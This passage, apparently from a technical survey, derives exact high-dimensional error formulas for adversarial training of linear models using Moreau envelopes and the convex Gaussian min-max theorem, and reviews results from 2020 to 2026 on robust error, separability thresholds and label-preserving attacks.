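which is the Huber function, as *Lecture Notes* (2026) on convex optimisation also derive. It is a parabola near zero and a straight line further out. With κ = 0.5, its value is 0.09 at x = 0.3 and 1.75 at x = 2. The envelope of the l1 norm of a vector is the sum of the Huber functions of its coordinates, because both terms in the definition split up by coordinate.

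For the hinge loss, f(v) = max(0, 1 − v), v stays at x if x ≥ 1, because the loss is already zero there. Below 1, moving v up by a small amount lowers the loss by the same amount, and again the move is worthwhile up to a distance of κ, or until v reaches 1. So the proximal point is x for x ≥ 1, it is 1 for x between 1 − κ and 1, and it is x + κ for smaller x. *Sharp Asymptotics and Optimal Performance for Inference in Binary Models* (2020) writes the same operator as a shifted soft threshold. The envelope is

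- 0 if x ≥ 1;
- (1 − x)²/(2κ) if 1 − κ ≤ x ≤ 1;
- 1 − x − κ/2 if x ≤ 1 − κ.

An attack that lowers every margin by u changes the loss from g(v) to g(v − u). Substituting v′ = v − u in the definition gives

min over v of (x − v)²/(2κ) + g(v − u) = M_g(x − u; κ)

So a shift inside the loss shifts the argument of the envelope and leaves κ unchanged. The table shows this for the hinge loss with κ = 0.5 and the shift of 0.45 from the four-weight example.

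| Argument before the shift | Envelope before | Argument after the shift | Envelope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.45 | 1.20 |

The hinge loss at 0.75 is 0.25. The envelope is only a quarter of that, because moving v from 0.75 to 1 eliminates the hinge loss and adds a penalty of 0.25²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.0625.

### Gaussian data in the proportional limit

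Taheri and colleagues treat two ways of generating the data. Both use a true weight vector θ, scaled here to Euclidean length 1.

In the Gaussian mixture model, the label y is +1 or −1 and the input x is yθ plus Gaussian noise. The two classes are clouds of the same shape centred on θ and −θ. In the generalised linear model, the inputs form a single Gaussian cloud around zero and the label depends on θ·x, possibly with randomness. For example, the label can be the sign of θ·x, or it can be +1 with probability given by the logistic function of θ·x.

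The theorem allows correlated inputs, but the steps are easiest to follow when the noise is uncorrelated and has variance 1 in every coordinate. The formulas below are for that case unless noted otherwise.

In the proportional limit, n and d both go to infinity while n/d stays fixed, for example at 3. In classical statistics, d is fixed and the fitted weights converge to a fixed vector as n grows. When d grows in proportion to n, the error in each weight remains as large as the weight itself. But averages over thousands of weights or examples hardly vary between datasets, and the test error depends only on such averages.

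The training problem is

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε/√d of g(yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ)) + r‖w‖₂²

where g is a convex, decreasing loss and r ≥ 0 is the strength of a ridge penalty. The inner maximisation has the solution already derived for margin losses, δᵢ = −(ε/√d) yᵢ sign(w), which leaves

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ g(yᵢ w·xᵢ − u) + r‖w‖₂², with u = ε‖w‖₁/√d

This u is the attack shift, the amount by which the adversary lowers every margin.

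The budget is ε/√d so that the shift and the margin stay comparable as d grows. If w has Euclidean length about 1, the margin y w·x is typically about 1 in size in either model, whatever d is, while ‖w‖₁ is of order √d for weights spread over the inputs. As d grows, a fixed budget per coordinate would make the shift much larger than the margin, and a budget of ε/d would make the shift vanish.

In the mixture model, θ has length 1, so its entries have a typical size of 1/√d and the class means are about 2/√d apart in each coordinate. If all the entries have exactly this size, an adversary with ε = 1 can shift every input by θ or −θ to centre both classes on zero. If the classes are equally common, no classifier can then do better than guessing. Tsipras and colleagues' many weak features, each with a mean of 3/√d, scale the same way.

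### Three numbers determine the test error

Split the trained weights into a part along the true direction and a part perpendicular to it:

w = mθ + w⊥

From here on, m is the weight along the true direction, not a margin, and a is the Euclidean length of w⊥, the part of the weights perpendicular to that direction. In a good classifier, m is large and a is small, because w⊥ comes from fitting accidents of the training set and adds only noise to the predictions.

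Now take a fresh example and let Z = y(θ·x) be the margin that the true weights would give it. The trained weights give it the margin

y w·x = mZ + aG

where G is a standard Gaussian variable independent of Z. They are independent because the label depends on x only through the direction θ, and Gaussian noise in perpendicular directions is independent. In the mixture model, Z is 1 plus a standard Gaussian variable. If the label is the sign of θ·x, then Z is the absolute value of one.

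An attack at test time with budget ε′/√d lowers the margin by u′ = uε′/ε, so the robust error is

probability that mZ + aG < u′

In the mixture model, mZ + aG is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation √(m² + a²). If Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t, the formula becomes

robust error = Q((m − u′)/√(m² + a²))

The standard error is the same expression with u′ = 0. Multiplying m, a and u by the same positive constant changes nothing, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change any prediction.

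Suppose m = 1 and a = 0.75, so the weights have Euclidean length 1.25. If they are spread like independent Gaussian values, ‖w‖₁/√d is 0.80 × 1.25, or about 1, so the shift is about equal to the budget parameter ε′.

| ε′ at test time | Error, mixture model | Error, label is the sign of θ·x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.25 | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| 0.5 | 34.5% | 39.2% |

In the mixture model, even a perfect direction (a = 0) would have a standard error of 15.9%, because the two clouds overlap. With sign labels, a perfect direction makes no errors on unchanged inputs, but attacks can still cause errors because many inputs lie close to the true boundary.

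These formulas hold for any sequence of weight vectors whose m, a and u converge. Taheri and colleagues state them in a separate lemma that covers attacks in any lq norm with q ≥ 1, replacing ‖w‖₁ with the dual norm of the weights. The hard part is finding the m, a and u that adversarial training leads to.

### Moving the l1 norm out of the loss

The norm ‖w‖₁ sits inside all n loss terms, and it involves all d weights at once. Taheri and colleagues point out that earlier analyses of ordinary training did not face this difficulty. They handle it by treating u as a variable in its own right and using a multiplier γ ≥ 0 to tie it to the weights. The problem becomes a minimisation over w and u and a maximisation over γ of

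(1/n) Σᵢ g(yᵢ w·xᵢ − u) + γ(ε‖w‖₁/√d − u) + r‖w‖₂²

If u were smaller than ε‖w‖₁/√d, the maximisation over γ would make the objective infinite. A larger u would only increase the loss. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues' solver uses the same device. Taheri and colleagues apply it later in their derivation, but introducing it early gives the same result and makes the steps easier to follow.

The l1 norm is now an ordinary penalty outside the loss, with coefficient εγ/√d. The value of γ is determined by the solution, where a small increase in u must raise the average loss by γ times that increase. So γ is the average steepness of the loss over the training examples at their worst-case margins. For the logistic loss, this is the average of the factor between 0 and 1 that multiplied the inner penalty's pull on each example.

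A second set of variables separates the data from the loss. Let vᵢ stand for the margin yᵢ w·xᵢ of training example i, and enforce that equation with a multiplier λᵢ. The objective is now

(1/n) Σᵢ g(vᵢ − u) + (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − vᵢ) + γ(ε‖w‖₁/√d − u) + r‖w‖₂²

to be minimised over w, v and u and maximised over λ and γ. The extra variables may look redundant, but they have a purpose. The data now appear in only one place, between λ and w, and they appear linearly.

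### Two Gaussian vectors in place of a matrix

Problems of this form can be simplified with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, proved in general form. Take a matrix X with n rows and d columns of independent standard Gaussian entries, and some function ψ that doesn't depend on X. The original problem is

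min over w, max over λ of λ·Xw + ψ(w, λ)

The simplified problem is

min over w, max over λ of ‖w‖₂ G·λ + ‖λ‖₂ H·w + ψ(w, λ)

where G is a vector of n independent standard Gaussian entries and H is a vector of d of them. With 3,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, this replaces three million random numbers with 4,000. More importantly, no random term now mixes the individual entries of w with those of λ. Each interacts only with the length of the other.

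The theorem implies that if the optimal value of the simplified problem is almost always close to some number, the optimal value of the original problem is almost always close to the same number. The probability that the original value is further than t from a given number is at most twice the corresponding probability for the simplified one. The theorem requires w and λ to range over closed, bounded, convex sets, and ψ to be continuous, convex in w and concave in λ. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a norm of the minimiser also has the same limit in both problems. This last result is the one needed here, because the aim is to find m, a and u rather than the training loss.

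Half of the theorem dates from the 1980s, when Yehoram Gordon proved a comparison inequality. It shows, without assuming convexity, that any likely lower bound on the simplified value is also a likely lower bound on the original value. For fixed w and λ, the random part of the original problem has variance ‖w‖₂²‖λ‖₂², and the random part of the simplified problem has twice that variance. To equalize the variances, Gordon's inequality adds ‖w‖₂‖λ‖₂ times another Gaussian number to the original problem. That number is negative half the time, and then it can only lower the value, which explains the factor of two in the probability. Mihailo Stojnic later saw that convexity gives the upper bound, the other half of the theorem.

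Thrampoulidis and colleagues illustrate the simplification with the smallest singular value of X, which is the shortest length of Xw when w has length 1. The simplified problem has the value ‖G‖₂ − ‖H‖₂, which is close to √n − √d. For 10,000 rows and 2,500 columns, this is 100 − 50 = 50. The theorem gives only a lower bound because the vectors of length 1 do not form a convex set, but older results on random matrices show that √n − √d is tight in the limit.

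Before applying the theorem, one has to deal with the labels, because yᵢxᵢ is not simply Gaussian. The split of w along θ takes care of that. The margin yᵢ w·xᵢ equals mZᵢ + yᵢ w⊥·xᵢ, where Zᵢ is the margin that the true weights give example i. The second part involves only directions perpendicular to θ, in which yᵢxᵢ is standard Gaussian noise, independent of Zᵢ. So the theorem applies to the second part, and everything else goes into ψ. The terms that contained the data become

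(1/n) [λ·(mZ + aG − v) + ‖λ‖₂ H·w⊥]

where Z is the vector of the Zᵢ. The domain in this problem isn't bounded, but Taheri and colleagues argue that the restriction can be dropped because the final problem has a bounded solution.

*Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (2023) lists phase retrieval, max-margin classifiers and distributionally robust regression among the method's applications besides adversarial training.

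### Minimising over the margins gives the envelope of the loss

The maximisation over λ is now easy. If λ has length β√n, its best direction is that of the vector mZ + aG − v, and the terms become

(β/√n) ‖mZ + aG − v‖₂ + (β/√n) H·w⊥

An envelope needs a squared distance, but this is an unsquared one. A standard trick converts it. For any positive number t, the smallest value of t²/(2τ) + τ/2 over τ > 0 is t itself, reached at τ = t. Using this on the first term gives

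(β/(2τn)) Σᵢ (mZᵢ + aGᵢ − vᵢ)² + βτ/2

Each vᵢ now appears in just two places, in this square and in its own loss. With κ = τ/β, minimising over it means finding

min over vᵢ of (mZᵢ + aGᵢ − vᵢ)²/(2κ) + g(vᵢ − u) = M_g(mZᵢ + aGᵢ − u; κ)

which is the shifted envelope from before. As n grows, the average of these n envelopes approaches an expected value,

E M_g(mZ + aG − u; κ)

where Z and G now stand for single random variables.

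The term mZ + aG in the envelope's argument has the same distribution as the margin of a fresh example. Training examples have different margins because the weights have adapted to them. In the simplified problem, the worst-case margin of a training example is the proximal point of a worst-case margin drawn from the fresh distribution. With the hinge loss and κ = 0.5, an example whose worst-case margin would be 0.75 if it were left out of training has one of 1 when it is included, and a margin of 0.2 becomes 0.7. A margin of 1.2 doesn't change, because the example has no loss to reduce. So κ measures how far training can adapt the model to any single example, which is a form of overfitting.

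Ordinary least squares, where everything has a closed form, shows the same thing without an adversary. Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, analysed regression with a general convex loss and regulariser. They found that the loss influences the error only through an average that they named the "expected Moreau envelope", and that the same is true of the regulariser. For the loss v²/2 the proximal point is x/(1 + κ). With noise of variance σ² and no regulariser, their equations give

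κ = 1/(n/d − 1)

and an estimation error of σ²/(n/d − 1), the known value. With three examples per input, κ is 0.5 and the estimation error is 0.5σ². A fresh residual then has variance 1.5σ², which is the noise plus the estimation error. Dividing the residual by 1 + κ = 1.5 divides its variance by 2.25, which leaves 0.67σ². This agrees with the textbook result that the average squared residual on the training set is σ²(1 − d/n). As n/d grows, κ goes to zero, the envelope turns back into the loss itself, and the difference between training and fresh examples disappears.

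### Minimising over the weights gives the envelope of the l1 norm

The remaining terms that involve individual weights are the noise term (β/√n) H·w⊥, the l1 penalty (εγ/√d)‖w‖₁ and the ridge penalty. The weights must also have component m along θ and length a perpendicular to it. Taheri and colleagues impose this with a second copy of the weights and further multipliers. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, this gives the same result as using a multiplier η for the component along θ and ν/(2a) for the squared length.

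Typical weights shrink as 1/√d, so it helps to rescale them. Let cⱼ = √d wⱼ be a rescaled trained weight and Tⱼ = √d θⱼ a rescaled true weight. Collecting the linear and quadratic terms into one square for each coordinate leaves the problem

(1/d) Σⱼ min over cⱼ of εγ|cⱼ| + (ν/(2a)) (cⱼ − bⱼ)²

with bⱼ = (a/ν)(ηTⱼ + β√(d/n) Hⱼ), plus terms that do not involve cⱼ. (The sign of Hⱼ doesn't matter, because a Gaussian variable and its negative have the same distribution.) Each of these small problems is εγ times the envelope of the absolute value, a Huber function, at bⱼ with parameter aεγ/ν. The proximal operator gives the trained weights:

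cⱼ = (a/ν) × soft threshold of (ηTⱼ + β√(d/n) Hⱼ) at level εγ

Each trained weight behaves like the true weight with Gaussian noise added, moved towards zero by εγ and then rescaled. The noise shrinks as the number of examples per input grows. The threshold εγ is proportional to the adversary's budget, and any weight whose noisy version is below it in absolute value is exactly zero.

This rule extends one from the closed-form derivation. In that derivation, m was the margin, and the best weights for the crude loss −m were the averages of yᵢxᵢⱼ moved towards zero by ε. In the mixture model, each average multiplied by √d equals Tⱼ + √(d/n) Hⱼ. The crude loss has a slope of −1 everywhere, so β, γ and η all equal 1 and the two rules agree. For the hinge or logistic loss, the noise and the threshold also depend on how well the model fits.

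The ridge penalty needs no envelope in this case, because ‖w‖₂² = m² + a². If the inputs have different variances, m and a measure the weights scaled by their inputs' standard deviations, so they don't determine ‖w‖₂². The ridge term then goes inside the second envelope, which becomes the envelope of |c| + (r/(εγ))c². That function's proximal operator applies a soft threshold and then divides by a constant greater than 1. With correlated inputs, the l1 norm mixes the coordinates and the envelope no longer splits into one-dimensional pieces. Taheri and colleagues also prove a theorem for that case, assuming that the d-dimensional envelope, divided by d, has a limit.

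### The scalar problem

Putting the pieces together gives a problem in eight numbers. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, Taheri and colleagues show that m, a and u solve

min over m, a, u, τ, max over β, γ, η, ν of

E M_g(mZ + aG − u; τ/β)

+ εγ E M_|·|((a/ν)(ηT + β√(d/n) H); aεγ/ν)

+ r(m² + a²) + βτ/2 − γu + ηm − (a/(2ν))(β²d/n + η²) − (ν/(2a))(m² + a²)

Here M_|·| is the Huber function, G and H are standard Gaussian variables, and T is drawn from the limiting distribution of the rescaled true weights. All the variables except m and η are nonnegative. The first line contains the loss, the second contains the l1 norm, and the third comes from the multipliers, the ridge penalty and completing the squares.

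| Symbol | Meaning at the solution |
|---|---|
| m | weight along the true direction |
| a | weight off the true direction |
| u | attack shift, the limit of ε‖w‖₁/√d |
| τ/β | κ, the room training has to raise each margin |
| β | root mean square of the slope of the loss envelope |
| γ | average steepness of the loss envelope, which sets the strength of the l1 penalty |
| η | strength of the true signal in the trained weights |
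| ν | sets the overall scale of the weights |

These numbers are deterministic. They depend on the training set only through n/d, and the solution is the same for almost every large dataset drawn from the model. The test error follows from the formula given earlier, with u′ = uε′/ε, and the theorem is that the trained classifier's actual error converges to this value.

To solve the problem, Taheri and colleagues set its eight derivatives to zero. The slope formula for envelopes turns the derivatives into averages of proximal operators, along with a similar formula for the derivative with respect to κ,

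−(x − prox_f(x; κ))²/(2κ²)

One of the resulting equations is m = E[T c], where m is the weight along the true direction, T is the true weight, and c is the trained weight, given by the thresholding in the previous step. The paper solves the eight equations by starting from a guess and applying them repeatedly until the values stop changing. Its simulations closely match the result with only 200 inputs.

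Without the ridge penalty, the formulas also require that no w gives every training example a positive worst-case margin. If one does, the weights can grow forever, as with the robust logistic loss of 2014, and m, a and u have no finite limits. This happens when n/d, the number of training examples per input, is too small. Taheri and colleagues conjecture a sharp threshold in n/d, which falls as ε rises because a stronger adversary makes the data harder to separate.

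### Without an attack, and with an l2 attack

It would be easy to conclude that the envelopes come from the adversary. The envelope of the loss doesn't. If ε = 0, then u = 0 and the second line of the scalar problem vanishes, but the first line remains as E M_g(mZ + aG; τ/β). One can then maximise over η and ν by hand, which leaves

min over m, a, τ, max over β of E M_g(mZ + aG; τ/β) + r(m² + a²) + βτ/2 − aβ√(d/n)

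This analysis of ordinary training is of the kind that Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi had carried out for regression. The envelope comes from minimising over the training margins, with or without an attack. An l-infinity adversary shifts the argument of the loss envelope by u and adds the l1 term, whose envelope then determines how the weights are distributed. Later papers on attacks against high-dimensional linear classifiers, such as *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025), rely on the same two tools.

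An l2 attack with budget ε lowers each margin by ε‖w‖₂. (It needs no factor of 1/√d, because ‖w‖₂ does not grow with d.) For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the norm is √(m² + a²), so the shift is already a function of m and a. It requires no new variable and no second envelope, and the scalar problem is the one for ordinary training with the first term replaced by

E M_g(mZ + aG − ε√(m² + a²); τ/β)

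In the mixture model the robust error under an l2 attack with budget ε′ is

Q(m/√(m² + a²) − ε′)

which depends only on the ratio of a to m. For m = 1 and a = 0.75, an l2 budget of 0.5 gives an error of 38.2%, compared with 34.5% for the l-infinity budget of 0.5/√d.

When the inputs are correlated, ‖w‖₂ is no longer a function of m and a, and a second envelope returns. The trick that turned an unsquared distance into a squared one also works on this norm, so the envelope is that of a square, which is a simple fraction:

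min over v of (x − v)²/(2κ) + v² = x²/(1 + 2κ)

Its argument again has the form x = pT + qH, where p and q are numbers, T describes the true weights and H is Gaussian noise. (With correlated inputs, T consists of the components of θ along the principal directions of the data.) The average of x² is p² + q² for any distribution of T with a mean square of 1. So under an l2 attack the true weights matter only through their length, as Taheri and colleagues point out. With correlated inputs, this holds only if θ does not favour the directions in which the data vary most or least, because κ differs between directions.

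The Huber function doesn't have this property, since its average depends on the whole distribution of T. For example, we can compare two true weight vectors of the same length, leaving out the noise for simplicity. In the first, every rescaled entry is 1 or −1. In the second, 1% of the entries are 10 or −10 and the rest are zero. With κ = 0.5, the average of x²/(1 + 2κ) is 0.5 for both. The average Huber function is 0.75 for the first and 0.01 × 9.75, or about 0.1, for the second. An l2 adversary is equally effective against both models, but an l-infinity adversary does far less damage when the true weights are concentrated on a few inputs.

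## 2020–2026: what the exact analysis predicts about standard and robust error

Theorists need to solve for only a few numbers to plot standard and robust error against the training budget ε, the test budget ε′ and the sample ratio n/d. The curves differ between regression and classification, and between l2 and l-infinity attacks. Much of the difference depends on whether training against the attack shortens the weight vector or changes its direction.

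### Shorter weights in regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, analysed linear regression with the squared loss and an l2 attack. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the target is θ·x plus Gaussian noise. In the case they plot, after rescaling, the true weights θ have length 1 and the noise has variance 1. Standard error here means the average squared error on unchanged inputs, and robust error means the same average on attacked inputs.

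For any fixed w, the residual on a fresh example is Gaussian with mean zero, and the standard error is its variance:

S = 1 + ‖w − θ‖₂²

The attack adds ε′‖w‖₂ to the absolute residual. The residual's average absolute value is about 0.80√S, so expanding the square gives

robust error = S + 1.60 ε′‖w‖₂√S + ε′²‖w‖₂²

The first term is smallest at w = θ, but shorter weights reduce the effect of the attack. Javanmard and colleagues show that every optimal compromise is a shortened copy of θ. For ε′ = 0.5 the formulas give:

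| Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 2.05 |
| 0.75θ | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52θ | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.25θ | 1.56 | 1.83 |

Shortening the weights by a quarter achieves most of the possible reduction in robust error and raises standard error only slightly. Shortening them below about 0.52θ makes both errors worse. More data can't remove the conflict between standard and robust error, because the table's values are already calculated for a learner that knows θ.

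Javanmard and colleagues trained models on limited data against a range of budgets ε and tested each one at ε′ = 0.5. The resulting pairs of standard and robust error form a curve above the optimal one, and the researchers prove that this curve approaches the optimal one as n/d grows. Simulations with 1,000 inputs closely matched the predicted curves.

Whether adversarial training raises standard error depends on n/d, the ratio of training examples to inputs. When n/d was below 1, raising ε from zero at first lowered the standard error, most steeply for n/d just below 1. The benefit faded above 1, and at n/d = 10 the standard error barely changed at first and then rose. This may be because shrinking a very noisy estimate reduces its error. The estimation error of ordinary least squares, 1/(n/d − 1), falls from 10 at n/d = 1.1 to 1 at n/d = 2 and 0.11 at n/d = 10, where there is little noise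 left to remove.

That estimation error grows without bound as d/n approaches 1, the point at which least squares can first fit the training data exactly. The error falls again as the number of inputs per example increases further. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because in many models the error also falls before it climbs to the peak. The peak remains under adversarial training, but it moves to higher d/n as ε grows. In this model the lowest error always occurs with more examples than inputs.

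### Turned weights in classification

Shortening the weights can't make a classifier more robust, because only their direction affects its predictions.

The case of unlimited data shows what each attack does to the direction. In the Gaussian mixture model, with class means θ and −θ, the noise contributes a multiple of w itself to the average gradient of the loss. Setting the whole gradient to zero then makes w a positive multiple of

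- θ − εw/‖w‖₂ for an l2 attack;
- θ − (ε/√d) sign(w) for an l-infinity attack with budget ε/√d.

The first condition makes w parallel to θ for any ε below the length of θ. The second moves each entry of θ towards zero by ε/√d, or to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that, which turns w away from θ. The same thresholded vector, with the test budget ε′ in place of ε, minimises the robust error. So with unlimited data, the best l-infinity training budget is the test budget. Training with it usually lowers standard accuracy, while l2 training does not.

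Taheri and colleagues prove a version of the l2 case. If θ has length 1 and both budgets are at most 1, the robust error approaches the Bayes robust error, the lowest that any classifier can achieve, as n/d goes to infinity. For limited data, they use the hinge loss with a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁴ and average the simulations over 20 runs with 200 inputs and 3,000 test examples.

Under l-infinity attacks, the best training budget was typically larger than the test budget, and it fell as n/d grew. The thresholding in the unlimited-data calculation helps explain this. With limited data, it acts on the true weights plus noise, and a higher threshold removes more of the noise. As the noise shrinks, the best threshold should fall towards ε′.

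The same reasoning fits their results for standard error. With very few examples per input dimension (small n/d), the training budget ε made no difference. A small ε reduced standard error at moderate n/d but increased it at large n/d, where the threshold was mainly removing signal.

Under l2 attacks, they found no such turning point, and raising ε kept lowering both errors. A strong l2 attack probably keeps more of the training examples on the sloping part of the hinge loss, where the solution resembles a plain average of yᵢxᵢ. In this model, that average is a very good estimate of the direction of θ.

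Both errors only fell as n/d grew, so there was no double descent in these simulations. The squared loss requires the model to hit each target exactly, which takes extreme weights when n/d is near 1, while the hinge loss accepts any margin above 1. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) also saw no double descent in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, but they point out that others had found it in ordinary classification when the learner observes only some of the relevant inputs.

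### Robust separability

The error curves of Taheri and colleagues do have a second sharp drop. It comes just after the sample ratio at which the training data stop being robustly separable. A training set is robustly separable at budget ε if some w satisfies

yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every example i

The 1 in the condition could be any positive number, because scaling up w scales up the left-hand side. For attacks bounded in another norm, that norm's dual replaces ‖w‖₁. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi rewrite the condition as ordinary separability with a bound on the weights, where some w with ‖w‖₁ at most 1/ε must give every example a margin above 1. A larger ε tightens the bound and allows fewer weight vectors.

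They prove that in the Gaussian mixture model there is a sharp threshold. In the proportional limit, the data are almost always robustly separable when n/d is below it and almost never when n/d is above it. For an l2 attack and class means of length 1, their formula simplifies to

threshold = max over t between −1 and 1 of (1 − t²) / E[max(0, G − t + ε)²]

where G is a standard Gaussian variable and t is the cosine of the angle between w and θ.

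| l2 budget ε | Threshold in n/d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.72 |

At ε = 1, no classifier beats guessing on attacked test examples. But with fewer than 0.72 training examples per input dimension, some linear classifier gets the whole training set right under attack, so perfect robust accuracy on a small training set may not indicate any robustness on new data.

For an l-infinity attack, the threshold also depends on how the entries of θ are distributed. The theorem expresses this through the spherical width of a set of allowed weight vectors, which is how far the set extends on average in a random direction. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also prove a version for correlated inputs, provided the class means lie along a principal direction of the noise.

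For generalised linear models, the threshold under attack was still only a conjecture by Taheri and colleagues. Others had proved that a threshold exists without an attack, at a sample ratio above 2.

On separable data the adversarial logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights, but gradient descent still settles on a direction. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that, with a small enough step size, this is the direction of the robust support vector machine:

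minimise ‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every i

(They list the hinge loss as another case, but gradient descent on the hinge loss stops as soon as every worst-case margin reaches 1, and the weights at that point need not be the shortest.)

For an l2 attack the constraint contains ε‖w‖₂ instead. Dividing it by ‖w‖₂ gives

yᵢ w·xᵢ/‖w‖₂ ≥ 1/‖w‖₂ + ε

Minimising ‖w‖₂ now means finding the direction that puts the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary. The budget ε only adds a constant, so the direction and the standard accuracy are the same for every ε that leaves the data separable. With an l-infinity attack, the last term becomes ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on the direction, so training shifts towards weights concentrated on fewer inputs.

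Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi ran simulations with 400 inputs and 100 trials per point, and the results matched their formulas closely. Standard accuracy changed with ε as follows:

| Attack | While the data are separable | Once they are not |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | constant | rises |
| l-infinity | falls | rises, then falls |
| l1 | falls | rises, then falls |

The threshold falls as ε rises, so a single dataset can pass from the first regime to the second. In that case, its standard accuracy under l-infinity training falls, rises and falls again as ε increases. With only half as many examples as input dimensions, the data stayed separable at every l-infinity budget plotted, so standard accuracy did not recover.

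Their robust accuracy curves use the same budget for training and testing, so models trained with a larger budget are also tested against a stronger attack. A falling curve therefore doesn't mean that a larger training budget made the model less robust to an attack of fixed size.

### Features that are useful but fragile

So far all the inputs have had the same variance. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, divided the inputs into blocks with different variances. A feature is useful in their sense if its contribution to θ·x agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst attack. Their budgets limit a weighted l2 norm, so the worst-case margin in training is

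y w·x − ε√(Σⱼ Δⱼwⱼ²)

where a larger Δⱼ means that training defends more strongly against changes to input j.

A small example shows why the variances matter. Suppose the label is the sign of 0.1x₁ + x₂, where x₁ has standard deviation 10 and x₂ has standard deviation 1. Both features contribute equally to the label, but an attacker who changes x₁ by 1 moves the sum by only 0.1, while the same change in x₂ moves it by 1. The table compares a classifier that uses both features with one that uses only x₁, under an ordinary l2 attack.

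| Test budget | Error using both features | Error using only x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 25.4% |
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 52.3% | 29.1% |

Giving up the fragile feature is a mistake against a weak attack and pays off against a strong one.

Tanner and colleagues prove that, with only one type of feature, the difference between adversarial and ordinary training vanishes as n/d grows. For large n/d, their standard and robust errors differ by at most a constant times d/n. This is again the l2 case in which only the length of w changes. Tanner and colleagues remark that the result also covers the setting of the 2020 regression paper. It can cover that paper's inputs and attack, but not its squared error, which depends on the length of w even with unlimited data.

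When two blocks of features were equally useful but differed in robustness, the choice of defence mattered even with abundant data. Tanner and colleagues split robust error into standard error and boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but an attack can flip. Defending the fragile block more strongly raised standard error and lowered boundary error, so robust error could rise or fall. Defending all features equally worked well, because a uniform attack already does the most damage through the fragile ones.

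The trade-off also depends on which directions the attack perturbs. If it acts mainly on directions irrelevant to the label, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy. If it acts along θ, there is a single best training budget, which has to be found by a method such as cross-validation. A ridge penalty could not replace adversarial training in this model, because the standard error still varied with ε even after the ridge coefficient was tuned to minimize it.

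### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

Robust error counts every successful attack, even one that changes the correct answer. If an adversary turns a picture of a 3 into a real 7, a classifier that answers "7" has not really made a mistake. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* excludes such attacks by requiring θ·δ = 0, so that the perturbation δ does not change the true score θ·x.

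This restriction changes the dual-norm formula in a simple way. When θ·δ = 0, the shift w·δ equals (w − νθ)·δ for any number ν. Hölder's inequality then gives one upper bound for each ν, and the smallest of these is exact:

largest shift = ε × min over ν of ‖w − νθ‖₁

When a perturbation δ must satisfy θ·δ = 0, the largest shift in the model's output is ε times the l1 distance from the weights to the line of multiples νθ, rather than ε times their l1 norm. Take the four weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0) from earlier, and suppose the true weights θ are (2, −1, 0, 0). The distance is smallest at ν = 1.5, where it is 1. With ε = 0.1, the largest shift is 0.1, compared with 0.45 for an unrestricted attack. The perturbation (0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0) achieves it.

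If the labels have no noise, the error under restricted attacks with budget ε equals the ordinary robust error with budget ρε, where ρ is the ratio of the two shifts (0.22 in this example). For standard Gaussian inputs and an l2 attack, ρ is the sine of the angle between w and θ. A classifier with m = 1 and a = 0.75, as in the earlier calculations, has ρ = 0.6. An l2 attack with budget 0.5 can flip its prediction on 38% of inputs, but on only 24% if the attack must preserve the true score.

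A classifier with exactly the right direction has ρ = 0. All of its robust errors come from attacks that alter the true score, and no training method could avoid them without losing accuracy elsewhere. This may explain why Taheri and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly improved robust error at a given n/d when the label was the sign of θ·x. Many inputs in that model lie close to the true boundary, so much of the error was probably unavoidable.

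The requirement is stricter than necessary, since an attack can change θ·x slightly without changing its sign. The new measure therefore understates the danger from label-preserving attacks, while ordinary robust error overstates it. The same 2026 conference paper also studies models that receive only transformed versions of the underlying variables. Adding parameters to these models could improve overall robustness while making particular subsets of inputs more vulnerable, and some trends reversed at extreme parameter counts.

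### Training step by step

All these results describe where training ends, whereas *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) follows stochastic gradient descent through training under l2 attacks. Each step takes a new example from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, perturbs it in the worst way for the current weights, and updates the weights with a learning rate proportional to 1/d. A single run is random, but its adversarial risk follows the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations more closely as d grows.

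For the squared loss and a single Gaussian class, the robust error formula shows what the attack does to an average step. Half its gradient with respect to w is

(1 + 0.80ε‖w‖₂/√S) · ½∇S + (ε² + 0.80ε√S/‖w‖₂) w

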